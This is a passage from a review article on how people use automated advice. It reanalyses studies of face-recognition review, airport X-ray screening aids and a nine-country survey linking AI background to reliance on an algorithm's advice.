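People using a face-recognition system have also been less accurate than the system alone in studies with other photographs and procedures. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, 160 people improved from 82.2 to 91.3 per cent accuracy with help from a system that was right 95 per cent of the time. Those who said they trusted the system improved more than those who did not, but neither group was as accurate as the system. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) compared people's results with mathematical models of how a person might combine their own judgement with the system's. The results were closest to those of the least efficient models.

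Hua and colleagues give the clearest view of individual trials because their participants answered both before and after seeing the advice. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent with the advice, while the system's own accuracy was 92.3 per cent. Judging from the published counts, when the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched to it about half the time if it was right and about four times in ten if it was wrong. Their decisions about when to switch were slightly better than random.

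Participants relied mainly on their own confidence. They marked each answer as a guess, probable or definite. The next table shows how often they switched to the system's answer, as a share of all trials at each confidence level, including trials where they already agreed with it.

| First answer | Accuracy of first answer | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 57.1% | 30% | 33% |
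| Probably | 63.2% | 16% | 15.4% |
| Definitely | 73.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Confidence was only weakly correlated with accuracy. People were wrong on about a quarter of the answers they called definite. When the system contradicted a definite answer, it was right in roughly 80 per cent or more of cases, but people switched in fewer than a third of them. By the standard of the previous section, they should have deferred to the system even when they felt certain.

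The evidence that people overrate their own ability is mixed. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants underestimated how well they had done alone, guessing 64 per cent when they had scored 82 per cent. They knew that the system was right 95 per cent of the time, yet on average they predicted that they would score only 81.5 per cent with its help. About four in five expected to do worse than the system, although they could have equalled it by accepting every label.

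One possible reason is that the instructions asked people for their own decision, and accepting every label may have felt like not doing the job. Another is that people judge one pair at a time. Someone can believe that a system is better overall and still think that the noses in one pair look different.

### When the system makes its own mistakes

The mistakes in these experiments were artificial, because researchers had to reverse the answers of a system that made few or none. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used genuine mistakes. They ran Facenet, an openly available face-recognition program, on 200 pairs of cropped greyscale photographs, half showing white men and half Arab men. The program could not classify two pairs and got 92.9 per cent of the others right.

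In their first experiment, 94 people, nearly all living in Germany, judged 192 pairs in four blocks. They had no advice in one block. In the other three, they believed they were using different systems, one 95 per cent accurate, one 70 per cent accurate and one of unknown accuracy, but Facenet supplied all the advice.

People did better with advice than without it when they believed the system was 95 per cent accurate and when they did not know its accuracy. The improvement was smaller and less certain when they believed it was 70 per cent accurate. But performance did not differ reliably between the three blocks with advice, so the experiment is weak evidence that the stated accuracy changed how well people did. Carragher and Hancock also found no reliable effect of telling people the system's true accuracy.

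Performance was 19.3 per cent better on pairs with right advice than on pairs with wrong advice. Kokje and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial over-reliance, but the difference probably overstates the effect of the advice. Only 14 of the 192 pairs carried wrong advice. These were the pairs the software had got wrong, and some of them were presumably difficult for people too. Eleven of the 14 showed Arab faces, while 88 per cent of the participants were white, and people tend to be worse at matching faces of another race. The 10 to 12 points in the first experiment by Carragher and Hancock are a fairer measure, because they come from comparing the same pairs with and without advice.

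In the second experiment, 78 people judged three blocks of 40 pairs, in which 50, 10 or 5 per cent of the pairs did not match. Their overall performance did not differ reliably between blocks, though they tended to answer "same" more often when non-matching pairs were rare. The 5 per cent block contained only two non-matching pairs, one of them with wrong advice, so it can't show how well people catch impostors when impostors are rare. Each block also used different faces, and differences in difficulty could have hidden an effect or created one.

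In the third experiment, 75 people judged 160 pairs. For half of them, the screen showed a similarity rating as a percentage alongside the label. People performed 1.13 per cent better with the ratings, and the improvement came only from pairs with correct advice. When the advice was wrong, they did slightly worse with ratings, though that difference could be due to chance. They also chose "definite" more often. The ratings seem to have made the label more convincing without helping people decide when to doubt it.

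This is striking because the ratings could have helped people spot the mistakes. Facenet's mistakes tended to have scores close to the threshold between "match" and "mismatch". The pattern was even clearer in the second row of the earlier table, where Carragher and Hancock added similarity scores to the labels. The wrong labels always had scores of 0.45 or 0.55, closer to the threshold of 0.50 than any right label, so anyone who knew this could have caught both mistakes. Participants knew the threshold, but apparently not that mistakes were more common near it, and the scores made no reliable difference to their accuracy.

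### Hard pairs and bad systems

In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) varied both the difficulty of the faces and the accuracy of the system. They recruited 320 people online and showed each 30 pairs of faces, 24 of which matched. The pairs came from a "normal" or a "hard" set, which the researchers had sorted by how unsure people were in a pilot study. Most participants gave an answer, saw the system's suggestion with a similarity score, and could then change their answer. Without any system, people scored 67 per cent on the normal pairs and 57 per cent on the hard ones.

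| Accuracy of the system | Normal pairs, before and after advice | Hard pairs, before and after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% → 80% | 58% → 65% |
| 50% | 69% → 66% | 55% → 56% |
| 5% | 64% → 61% | 54% → 38% |

Each figure comes from only 20 people, so changes of a few points mean little, but the 16-point fall on hard pairs is harder to dismiss. On normal pairs, people mostly kept their answers when the worst system contradicted them. On hard pairs, the worst system hurt their performance more than the best system helped it.

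The result helps explain how people detect bad advice, although no police force would buy a system that is wrong 95 per cent of the time. People can notice that a system is unreliable only by checking its answers on pairs they are sure about, and a set of hard pairs contains few of these. A questionnaire after the task supports this explanation. People who had judged normal pairs rated the more accurate systems as more useful, while people who had judged hard pairs saw much less difference between good and bad systems. In principle, the people who judged hard pairs could have done very well with the worst system by reversing nearly all its answers.

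The wrong advice in this experiment was also unusually persuasive. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues created it by reversing the similarity score, so that a pair that really scored 0.9 was shown as 0.1. A mistaken suggestion therefore looked just as certain as a correct one, whereas Facenet's real mistakes were mostly borderline cases.

Other groups used a system whose accuracy fell from 95 to 50 to 5 per cent during the session. On normal pairs, people lost four points without a warning and one point when a message announced each change of system. The difference is small, but it fits an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, described by Kokje and colleagues, in which people accepted more wrong advice after a round where all the advice was right.

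### People who beat the system

Some people are more accurate with a face-recognition system's advice than the system is alone. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the system was right on 38 of 40 face pairs, and a few people got all 40 right with its help. They must have followed every correct label and corrected both wrong ones, which is what human review is meant to do.

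Cases in which people outscored the system are hard to interpret. In the first experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 40 of the 94 participants scored higher than the system when they did not know its accuracy, but 30 also did so in the block with no advice. Many people who beat the system, Facenet, were evidently skilled or lucky enough to do so without advice. In the second experiment, 29 of 78 people beat the system in the block where 5 per cent of pairs did not match. Someone who answered "same" to every pair in that block, without looking at the faces, would have scored 95 per cent, compared with the system's 92.5, but would have let every impostor through.

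Luck can also make advice look harmful. Three people in the trust experiment made no mistakes in the unaided half, then made one, two and three mistakes respectively with the system's help. A perfect score can only stay the same or fall, and the second half used different faces, so these results are poor evidence that the advice misled these three people.

A better test of teamwork is whether a person with advice scores higher than both the system alone and the same person without advice, and does so again on a new set of faces. Skill at face matching does not seem to guarantee success on this test. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, people who were better at face matching did not gain more from the advice than others did.

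Averages may also hide differences between people. If half of a group accepted every label and the other half ignored them all, the group would show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, although each person made mainly one kind of error. In the same experiment, the standard deviation of people's scores rose from 8.1 points without advice to 10.8 points with it, which is consistent with some people following the system much more than others. But a complete split is unlikely. Participants in Hua and colleagues' study were far more willing to switch when guessing than when they felt certain, which suggests that the same person accepts some wrong advice and rejects some right advice, depending largely on how each pair looks.

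### How far do laboratory photographs resemble real ones?

Kokje and colleagues used pairs of photographs taken minutes apart, in good light and with the person facing the camera, whereas a passport photograph can be ten years old. Carragher and Hancock used more varied pictures, taken on different days and in natural settings, but these were still fairly sharp and frontal, and the real face-recognition system made no mistakes on them. Pictures from a street camera or a doorbell are often much worse.

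Poorer pictures would probably make people rely on the software more. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports that labels moved people's answers further when masks covered part of the faces. A shorter look has a similar effect. Hua and colleagues found that people changed their answer on 17.7 per cent of trials after a two-second look, compared with 14.8 per cent after ten seconds. The extra reliance helped them, since the advice was usually right. Viewing time affected their scores less with advice (77.6 per cent after two seconds and 79.8 per cent after ten) than without it. They did not clearly accept more of the system's mistakes after the shorter look, but the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase.

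Whether greater reliance is good outside the laboratory depends on how accurate the software is on the same bad pictures. If it remains accurate when people can no longer tell the faces apart, they should follow it more than they do in these experiments. If poor light or an old photograph also makes the software less accurate, its advice will be wrong more often just when people are least able to notice. None of the experiments with realistic error rates used pictures bad enough to show which is the case, because the researchers chose photographs on which the software performed well.

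The kind of mistake matters too. Most of these experiments divided the system's errors about evenly between matching and non-matching pairs, but real border systems do not. Carragher and Hancock report that the European border agency's guidance allows automated gates to accept fewer than 0.1 per cent of impostors but turn away up to 5 per cent of genuine travellers. Since nearly all travellers are genuine, almost every mistake an officer sees will be a genuine traveller wrongly judged "different". Howard and colleagues suspect that officers may then habitually explain away and overrule "different" results, including the rare correct one.

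## Can human reviewers catch the errors that an accurate system still makes?

People catch most of the false matches that accurate face-recognition software makes, at least when the photographs are good and no label shows the software's decision. They catch a smaller share when the software runs at a strict threshold, because the remaining false matches are closer lookalikes. They also do worse when errors are rare. Airport screeners often miss bombs that their software did not mark.

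### False matches at three security settings

Most of the experiments in the previous section used artificial mistakes, but Edakoth and colleagues collected real ones. They ran four commercial algorithms on good-quality, passport-style photographs of 2,087 people and picked out pairs of different people with high similarity scores, excluding twins. Because each algorithm scores similarity on its own scale, they classified the pairs by false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that score above a given threshold.

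They sorted the pairs into three bands. An algorithm would accept a pair in the loosest band at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 but reject it at 1 in 10,000. Pairs in the middle band would be accepted at 1 in 10,000 but rejected at 1 in 100,000, and those in the strictest band accepted at 1 in 100,000 but rejected at 1 in a million. At all these settings, the four algorithms missed no more than about 1 per cent of true matches.

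The researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs in each band for each algorithm and added three matching pairs. The 801 reviewers had no training for the task. Each judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a tablet, with no time limit, using a seven-point scale like the one in the booklet experiment. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different".

| False match rate of the band | Non-matching pairs wrongly accepted | d′ | c |
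|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The 10 per cent figure follows from the published d′ and c. Reviewers' errors more than doubled from the loosest band to the strictest, while the share of false matches they caught fell from 91.5 to 79 per cent. Nearly all of that decline came between the middle band and the strictest. Edakoth and colleagues cite d′ values of 1.64 to 1.75 for a widely used test of face-matching ability, so the pairs in the strictest band were harder than those psychologists normally use.

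These reviewers saw no AI advice, so the results show how hard the software's errors are to catch but don't measure deference. A "match" label would probably raise the error rates. If it added 6 to 12 percentage points, as wrong labels did in the experiments described earlier, reviewers would accept roughly 27 to 33 per cent of the strictest band instead of 21 per cent.

The mix of pairs may also have made the reviewers look better than they were. Nine of every 12 pairs did not match, which could have made people readier to answer "different", as Edakoth and colleagues acknowledge. Reviewers also failed to accept 33 per cent of the matching pairs, so human review removes correct matches too. That rate is probably too high for ordinary matching pairs, because these were the lowest-scoring ones above the strictest setting.

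Reviewers missed some algorithms' errors more often than others'. In the strictest band, the published d′ and c imply that they accepted about 17 per cent of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24 per cent from the third and 29 per cent from the fourth. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider this when choosing between equally accurate products. The suggestion is sensible, but each percentage rests on only three pairs of faces, so one unusually similar pair could make an algorithm seem badly suited to human review, no matter how many reviewers judged that pair.

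### A stricter threshold leaves fewer errors, but harder ones

People are better at checking the results of a looser threshold, but that does not make it safer. Suppose that software makes 10 million comparisons between different people. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 it produces 10,000 false positives, and at 1 in 100,000 it produces 100. The next table divides the 10,000 false positives into bands and applies the reviewers' acceptance rates to each.

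| False match rate of the band | False positives | Share that reviewers accept | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 8.5% | 765 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 900 | 10% | 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 90 | 21% | 19 |
| Below 1 in a million | 10 | 21% (assumed) | 2 |

With the threshold at 1 in 1,000, reviewers see the false positives in all four rows and let about 876 through. With the threshold at 1 in 100,000, they see only those in the bottom two rows and let about 21 through. They catch 79 per cent of the errors instead of 91 per cent, but let about 40 times fewer through. The bottom row is a guess, because the experiment included no pairs that close. Even if reviewers accepted all ten false positives in that row, the totals would be 884 and 29.

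The stricter setting also saves a lot of work. Most of the volunteers finished their 12 pairs within ten minutes, or 50 seconds a pair. At that pace, checking 10,000 false positives would take nearly 140 hours, while checking 100 would take less than an hour and a half.

The numbers of surviving errors are probably overestimates, because the study tested people on only the three hardest pairs in each band, which were near its upper edge. With about 2.2 million comparisons per algorithm, the loosest band contained roughly 2,000 pairs and the strictest about 20. If difficulty rises steadily with the similarity score, the average acceptance rate across the strictest band would be between 10 and 21 per cent, and between 9 and 19 of its 90 errors would get through.

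Review would also be harder in real searches because police may search databases of millions of faces, which contain closer lookalikes than a group of 2,087 people, and their pictures are often poor. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do worse still at settings beyond 1 in a million. A strict threshold also makes the software miss more true matches. That increase was small on these photographs but could be much larger on images from a street camera.

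The weaker check matters most to whoever acts on a reviewer's confirmation. In the loosest band, reviewers accepted 67 per cent of matching pairs and 8.5 per cent of non-matching pairs, so an answer of "same" multiplies the odds that a pair matches by about eight (67 divided by 8.5). In the strictest band, it multiplies them by only about three. An investigator who treats the software and the reviewer as two equally strong pieces of evidence will be too confident, especially if the reviewer also saw the software's label.

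### When non-matching pairs are rare

A passport officer may see thousands of genuine travellers for every impostor, whereas the reviewers in this experiment saw mostly non-matching pairs. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Researchers found this effect in the earlier face-matching work mentioned above.

Part of this is reasonable if the reviewer wants to be right as often as possible. When nine pairs in ten match, the best criterion for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.24, as in the strictest band, is −ln(9)/1.24, or about −1.77. The reviewer would then answer correctly on 90.5 per cent of pairs but accept about 87 per cent of impostors, and so be almost useless as a safeguard.

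If missing an impostor were nine times as bad as delaying a genuine traveller, the best criterion would return to 0. The reviewer would then accept about 27 per cent of impostors and turn away the same share of genuine travellers, which an airport could tolerate only with a quick second check.

Mueller and colleagues studied the effect of AI advice under these conditions. They recruited 110 people living in London and told them that about one pair in ten would not match and that the system had been more than 99.9 per cent accurate in earlier tests. Participants judged each pair by eye, then saw it again with the system's output and gave a second answer. The output was a similarity score for 54 participants and only "match" or "mismatch" for the other 56.

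Both kinds of advice improved sensitivity by about the same amount, but the people who saw only yes-or-no advice answered "same" more often and made more mistakes on non-matching pairs. This bias was already clear in the first 40 of the 160 pairs, and it affected the answers people gave before they saw the advice on a pair. After a long run of "match" results, they seem to have expected the next pair to match too.

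It is less clear that the yes-or-no advice created this leaning. Mueller and colleagues later asked another 111 people to judge the same pairs without mentioning any system. Their leaning towards "same" did not differ reliably from that of the yes-or-no group before advice, but it was stronger than that of the group given similarity scores. Perhaps people lean towards "same" when non-matching pairs are rare, even without advice, and the scores counteracted this bias by showing that some matches were less certain than others. The comparison is imperfect because the later group rated the similarity of every pair before making any decisions.

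People who saw similarity scores changed their confidence most when the score was far from the threshold and least when it was close. People who saw yes-or-no advice changed their confidence by about the same amount on every pair, so they became too confident on borderline pairs.

This system was never wrong, so participants who accepted an impostor on the second look overruled correct advice. Those mistakes are algorithm aversion by the definitions used here, even though a long run of correct "match" results may have encouraged them.

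Threats in baggage are rarer still. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* likewise attributes screeners' lower detection of rare threats to a shift towards answering that a bag is safe. To counter this shift, many airports insert prerecorded images of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, so that about 2 to 4 per cent of bags appear to contain a threat.

### Bombs that the software did not mark

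Omission errors are easier to study in baggage screening than in face matching, because a screener looks at every X-ray image but the software marks only some of them.

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 98 professional screeners at an international airport. Each screener judged 384 images, with up to 15 seconds per image. Of these images, 16 contained a bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife, all hidden inside electronic devices such as notebook computers and kettles. One group worked without an aid and saw the devices lying separately in trays. The other two groups had an aid that drew a red frame around possible explosives. One of them also saw the devices in trays, while the other saw them inside packed bags, where they were harder to inspect.

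The aid marked 12 of the 16 bombs and also raised 34 false alarms. The screeners knew how often it was right.

| Where the devices were | Marked bombs missed | Unmarked bombs missed | All bombs found | Bombs the aid marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In trays | 42% | 60% | 54% | 75% |
| In packed bags | 54% | 82% | 39% | 75% |

Screeners missed most of the bombs that the aid did not mark, and Huegli and colleagues conclude that they relied on the aid too much. That is hard to establish without knowing how many of the same bombs screeners would have missed unaided. The published text gives no exact rate for the group without an aid, but it reports that this group found reliably fewer bombs in trays than the 54 per cent found with the aid. People working alone must therefore have missed more than about 46 per cent. If the unmarked bombs were no harder to see than the others, the absence of a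 mark raised the miss rate by at most 14 percentage points, and perhaps not at all. For packed bags there was no group without an aid, so it is unknown how much of the 82 per cent miss rate was due to reliance and how much to the difficulty of the images.

Skitka's simulated flights gave a much clearer result because students without an aid hardly ever missed the events that the aid failed to announce. They could read the gauges easily when they looked. The screeners, however, had to find explosives disguised as the insides of a laptop, and looking harder may not have helped them much.

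A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), 99 professional screeners used an aid that again marked only 75 per cent of bombs. But these bombs were not built into electronic devices, so trained staff could recognise the wires and detonators. Screeners found 90 to 93 per cent of all the bombs. Even if they caught every bomb the aid marked, they must have found at least 60 per cent of those it missed. Professional screeners evidently keep looking at unmarked bags and often find what the aid missed if it is recognisable.

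In the same experiment, the aid also caused misses by marking the wrong part of a bag that contained a knife. Screeners missed about 8 percentage points more knives when some of its false alarms were misplaced in this way than when all of them were in harmless bags. The red frame may have distracted them, or they may have stopped searching once they had dealt with it. The size of the effect on the images with misplaced frames is uncertain. In a group where half of the knife images had one, the effect would be about 16 points if it came entirely from those images, but the overall increase in misses was no smaller in a group where only a quarter had one. The researchers suggest that consistently misplaced frames were easier to adapt to than a mixture of errors. Misplaced frames had no clear effect on how often screeners missed guns, which are easier to spot.

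Screeners in the 2022 experiment missed more bombs by dismissing correct alarms than by overlooking bombs the aid had not marked. In trays, they dismissed 42 per cent of 12 marked bombs, or about five, and overlooked 60 per cent of four unmarked ones, or about two and a half. Only 12 of the aid's 46 alarms were correct, so it is understandable that screeners dismissed many of them. Researchers call this the "cry-wolf" effect. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, argue that overall accuracy therefore describes an aid's reliability poorly, and that the share of its alarms that are correct should be reported too.

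### Why people check less when an aid is reliable

The aid in the 2022 experiment was much more reliable when it left an image unmarked than when it marked one. Of the 338 images without a red frame, only four contained a bomb. Screeners still had to search these images for guns and knives, which the aid did not detect, but they had little reason to expect a bomb. As an aid improves, checking unmarked images becomes less rewarding because it reveals a missed bomb less often.

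The effect is much larger when threats are as rare as they are in practice. Suppose that one bag in 10,000 contains a bomb and the aid marks 90 per cent of bombs. About one unmarked bag in 100,000 then contains a bomb. A screener who spends ten seconds on each unmarked bag would need nearly 280 hours, or about seven working weeks, to come across one. If the aid marked 99 per cent of bombs, coming across one would take more than a year. A screener who barely looked at the bags would almost never learn of a mistake in that time.

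Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, observed the reduced checking directly. They showed 45 novices each X-ray image briefly, then covered it except for a small window that the novices moved with a mouse. In half the trials, an aid indicated beforehand whether it had found a weapon. It was right 85 per cent of the time, and because most of its errors were false alarms, about 22 of every 23 "no threat" messages were correct.

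With the aid, people uncovered slightly less of the harmless bags before they stopped searching. Without it, they uncovered 22 percentage points more of the image in harmless bags than in bags with a weapon, where they could stop as soon as they found it. The aid reduced this difference to 18 points. People still found about 90 per cent of the weapons, but overall accuracy fell from 88.3 to 86.3 per cent, mainly because they called more harmless bags dangerous. The aid missed only one weapon in each block of 60 images, which is too few to usefully estimate how often people missed those weapons too.

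These novices did not depend more on the aid when they had less time. Those given five seconds per image searched less and missed more weapons than those given ten, but the difference was about the same with and without advice. Rieger and colleagues note that people did depend more on an aid in earlier experiments with much tighter limits.

In Zhou (2026), *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, eighteen students searched X-ray images of subway baggage with aids that were right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Students with the least reliable aid said they felt compelled to check every "safe" image carefully, while those with the most reliable aid said they were willing to leave such images to it. Both attitudes were consistent with the risk, since roughly one "safe" image in six contained a forbidden item at 70 per cent reliability, compared with one in 22 at 90 per cent.

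When the aid gave simple "danger" or "safe" messages, Zhou found that students' sensitivity was about 70 per cent higher than that of the aid alone at the lowest reliability and 11 per cent higher at the highest. The smaller gain does not prove that students searched less carefully, since a better aid leaves less for anyone to add. The estimates are rough because there were only six students at each level. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, which makes human help look more valuable than it was.

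A good aid can improve detection even if people check less. If an aid marks 90 per cent of bombs, someone who followed every alarm and never looked at an unmarked bag would miss the other 10 per cent. Screeners in the 2022 experiment missed far more than that in every condition. That person would do better without the aid only if they could find more than 90 per cent of bombs alone. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues similarly concluded in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (2018) that wider use of explosives detection would increase the number of bombs found. The greater danger is that people stop looking for things the aid was never designed to detect. The evidence on this is reassuring, since screeners in the 2022 experiment detected guns and knives about as well with the explosives aid as without it.

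Camera monitoring gives people fewer chances to catch what the system misses than baggage screening does. A screener has to decide on every bag, but a guard watching many camera feeds doesn't have to decide anything about a scene that triggers no alert. During live facial recognition, officers near the cameras can watch the crowd, but they can't compare each passer-by with a watchlist of thousands. At Ilford, officers could check the 12 alerts, but the alert record would not show any wanted person the system had missed among the thousands of other faces.

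## Does knowing more about AI lead to better reliance?

People who know more about AI do not clearly make better use of its advice. In a large survey experiment, people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers after AI advice slightly more often than people with very little background or a great deal. It is doubtful that this led them to make more mistakes. Trust in a system is more clearly linked to results. People who trust a system more gain more from its advice when it is more accurate than they are, but following it more readily would do harm if it were less accurate than they are.

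### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city residents. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

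Respondents started with five practice rounds with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. They then played ten real rounds, five easier and five harder, with ten or seven seconds to answer and some features partly or completely hidden. After most first answers, they received advice from a "team member", either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer. The survey described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the job and others as still in testing. In about one round in nine, respondents received no advice and could not change their answer.

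Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the descriptions of the algorithms didn't indicate how accurate the advice was. An algorithm described as "extensively tested" and one described as still in testing were both right about half the time.

### How the survey scored AI background

Horowitz and Kahn combined three scores into an index of "AI background" that runs from 0 to 1. Kahn and colleagues, who later reused the task with cadets, published the questions.

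| Component | Questions | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Contact with the subject, from never having heard of AI to extensive experience of AI research or development | 2/5 |
| Experience | Programming experience, use of nine kinds of application (such as translation websites and voice assistants), and whether the person thought each one used AI | 2/5 |
| Knowledge | Two quiz questions, one on what AI is and one on the types of AI | 1/5 |

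Knowledge has less weight in the index because the quiz was hard. Only 25 of 9,016 people answered both questions correctly. The average score on the full index was 0.23, and the highest was 0.86.

The component names are a little misleading. A person reaches the top of the familiarity scale by working in AI research, while much of the experience score comes from using everyday apps. The quiz mostly tests vocabulary, since one question asks people to recognise "supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning" as the correct list of types of machine learning. Neither question covers how often image-recognition software fails or on what kinds of pictures, which would have been more useful to someone deciding whether to believe an algorithm's identification of an aircraft.

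### A curve with a hump

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people with the least background in AI would be averse to it, those with a moderate background would rely on it too much, and those with the most would rely on it about the right amount. To test this, they fitted curves to the data from rounds with AI advice, controlling for age, sex, education, politics, country and practice score. The table shows the predicted chance that a person changed an answer.

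| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background (all three combined) | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

These figures come from the 2023 preprint. The abstract of the article that Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024 describes the same pattern.

All four curves rise and then fall, but they end at different levels, which matters for the theory. The people most familiar with AI still changed their answers more often than the least familiar, whereas the people who did best on the quiz changed theirs least of all. The rise is also small. Each person had AI advice in four or five rounds, so an increase from 20 to 25 per cent means about one extra changed answer for every four or five people.

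Horowitz and Kahn interpret the hump as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill in a subject overrate their own ability. They draw in particular on later work by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning on a "beginner's bubble", in which complete novices tend to be cautious, a little learning makes them overconfident, and further learning corrects the overconfidence. By this account, someone who has never knowingly used AI distrusts it, someone who has used a few apps thinks they understand it and expects too much of it, and someone who builds it knows where it fails.

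The Dunning-Kruger effect, a gap between what people think they know and what they actually know, is a plausible explanation, but the survey did not test it directly. Horowitz and Kahn could have estimated this gap from their self-report of familiarity and their quiz, but they added the two scores together. A better analysis would compare people who reported high familiarity and failed the quiz with people who reported the same familiarity and passed, although so few people passed that the comparison would be weak.

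Overconfidence may also reduce reliance on AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which discusses the limits of the Dunning-Kruger comparison, cites a 249-person experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overrated their own competence tended to follow AI advice too little. A beginner might change his answer more often because he overrates the AI, or less often because he overrates himself.

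Horowitz and Kahn fitted the curves only to rounds with AI advice, although they had about as many rounds with advice from a human analyst. If people with a moderate AI background were also the most willing to follow the analyst, the hump would reflect openness to advice in general and have little to do with beliefs about AI.

### Is a changed answer a mistake?

The curves show how often people changed their answers, which Horowitz and Kahn treat as a measure of reliance. To call the peak "automation bias" and the low end "algorithm aversion", they would need to show that people at the peak followed too much advice and people at the low end followed too little.

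With two possible answers, an adviser who is right at random half the time will contradict a person's first answer in about half of all rounds, however skilled the person is. If people changed answers only to agree with the adviser, a switching rate of 25 per cent means that those at the peak accepted about half of the advice that contradicted them. People at the low end of the index accepted about 40 per cent of such advice, and people at the high end accepted about a third.

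These differences would have had almost no effect on accuracy. Respondents got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, or 53 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If their first answers in the real rounds were equally good, advice that contradicted them was right 47 per cent of the time. If people at the peak changed five more answers per 100 rounds than people at the low end, without knowing which advice to believe, those five changes would have corrected 2.35 answers and spoiled 2.65, a net loss of 0.3 correct answers per 100 rounds.

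They are also hard to blame, because only the experimenters knew that the advice was worthless. Someone who does barely better than chance, and who is told that an algorithm has been extensively tested for the task, has good reason to accept its answer whenever the two disagree. That person would change about 50 per cent of their answers. By this standard, even people at the peak relied too little on a well-tested algorithm, and people with the most AI background fell furthest short of it.

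The appendix to the preprint contains better evidence that AI background helps. Horowitz and Kahn took people who had scored below 60 per cent during practice and counted how many of their changed answers were corrections and how many were new mistakes. Corrections made up around half of the changes among those with the least AI background and nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This suggests that people with more background were better at telling good advice from bad, which a switching rate cannot measure.

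This finding should be treated with caution for two reasons. Few people scored near the top of the index, and fewer still also had a poor practice score. The share of corrections also depends on the first answers, because if a person's first answers are wrong 70 per cent of the time, 70 per cent of their switches would be corrections even if they switched at random. There is no obvious reason why first answers should get worse as AI background increases, so the finding is worth following up with advice of realistic accuracy.

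Kahn and colleagues later tested this more directly, using 870 of the easier rounds in which the algorithm gave wrong advice. The participants were either cadets or university-educated people aged 25 or under from the original survey. Their AI background did not predict whether they followed the advice. However, the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a rise followed by a fall.

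### Where does the curve turn?

If the Dunning-Kruger interpretation is used to guide training, it matters whether most people are on the rising or falling part of the curve, but the survey results conflict on this.

Horowitz and Kahn's simple averages, without any adjustment, peak at a background score of around 0.2. That is close to the score of the typical respondent, so teaching people more about AI would tend to reduce their switching. The fitted curve puts the peak elsewhere. In the equation behind it, background raises the chance of switching in proportion to 1.289 times the score, and lowers it in proportion to 1.547 times the score squared. A curve of this form reaches its highest point at

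1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547) ≈ 0.42

About three-quarters of respondents scored below 0.31, on the rising part of the fitted curve. A short course on AI would therefore be expected to make most of them switch more.

The shape of the equation may explain part of the disagreement. A squared term forces the curve to be roughly symmetrical around its peak, so if the true relationship rises quickly and then declines slowly, the fitted peak will be too far to the right. The adjusted curve also covers only 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice, presumably because many people did not state their politics or answered "don't know" to questions about AI. Those who answered "don't know" probably include many of the people with the least AI background, so the low end of the curve may describe an unusual group.

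The evidence for the high end is weaker still. The published coefficients reproduce the reported 16 per cent only at a background score of 1.0, which no respondent had. At 0.86, the highest score in the survey's summary table, they give about 19 per cent, hardly different from the 20 per cent at the bottom of the scale. Some respondents did reach the top of the knowledge scale, but only the 25 who answered both questions correctly. The data therefore support a rise from low to moderate background better than the fall at higher scores.

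The cadets provide a rough check. On a slightly different version of the index they averaged 0.41, almost exactly where the fitted curve peaks, while comparable civilians averaged 0.25. If background drove switching as the curve implies, the cadets should have changed their answers at least as often as the civilians, but they did so much less often. Something other than general AI background must explain the difference, and the cadets' much better practice scores are one obvious candidate.

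### Practice scores, trust and claims about testing

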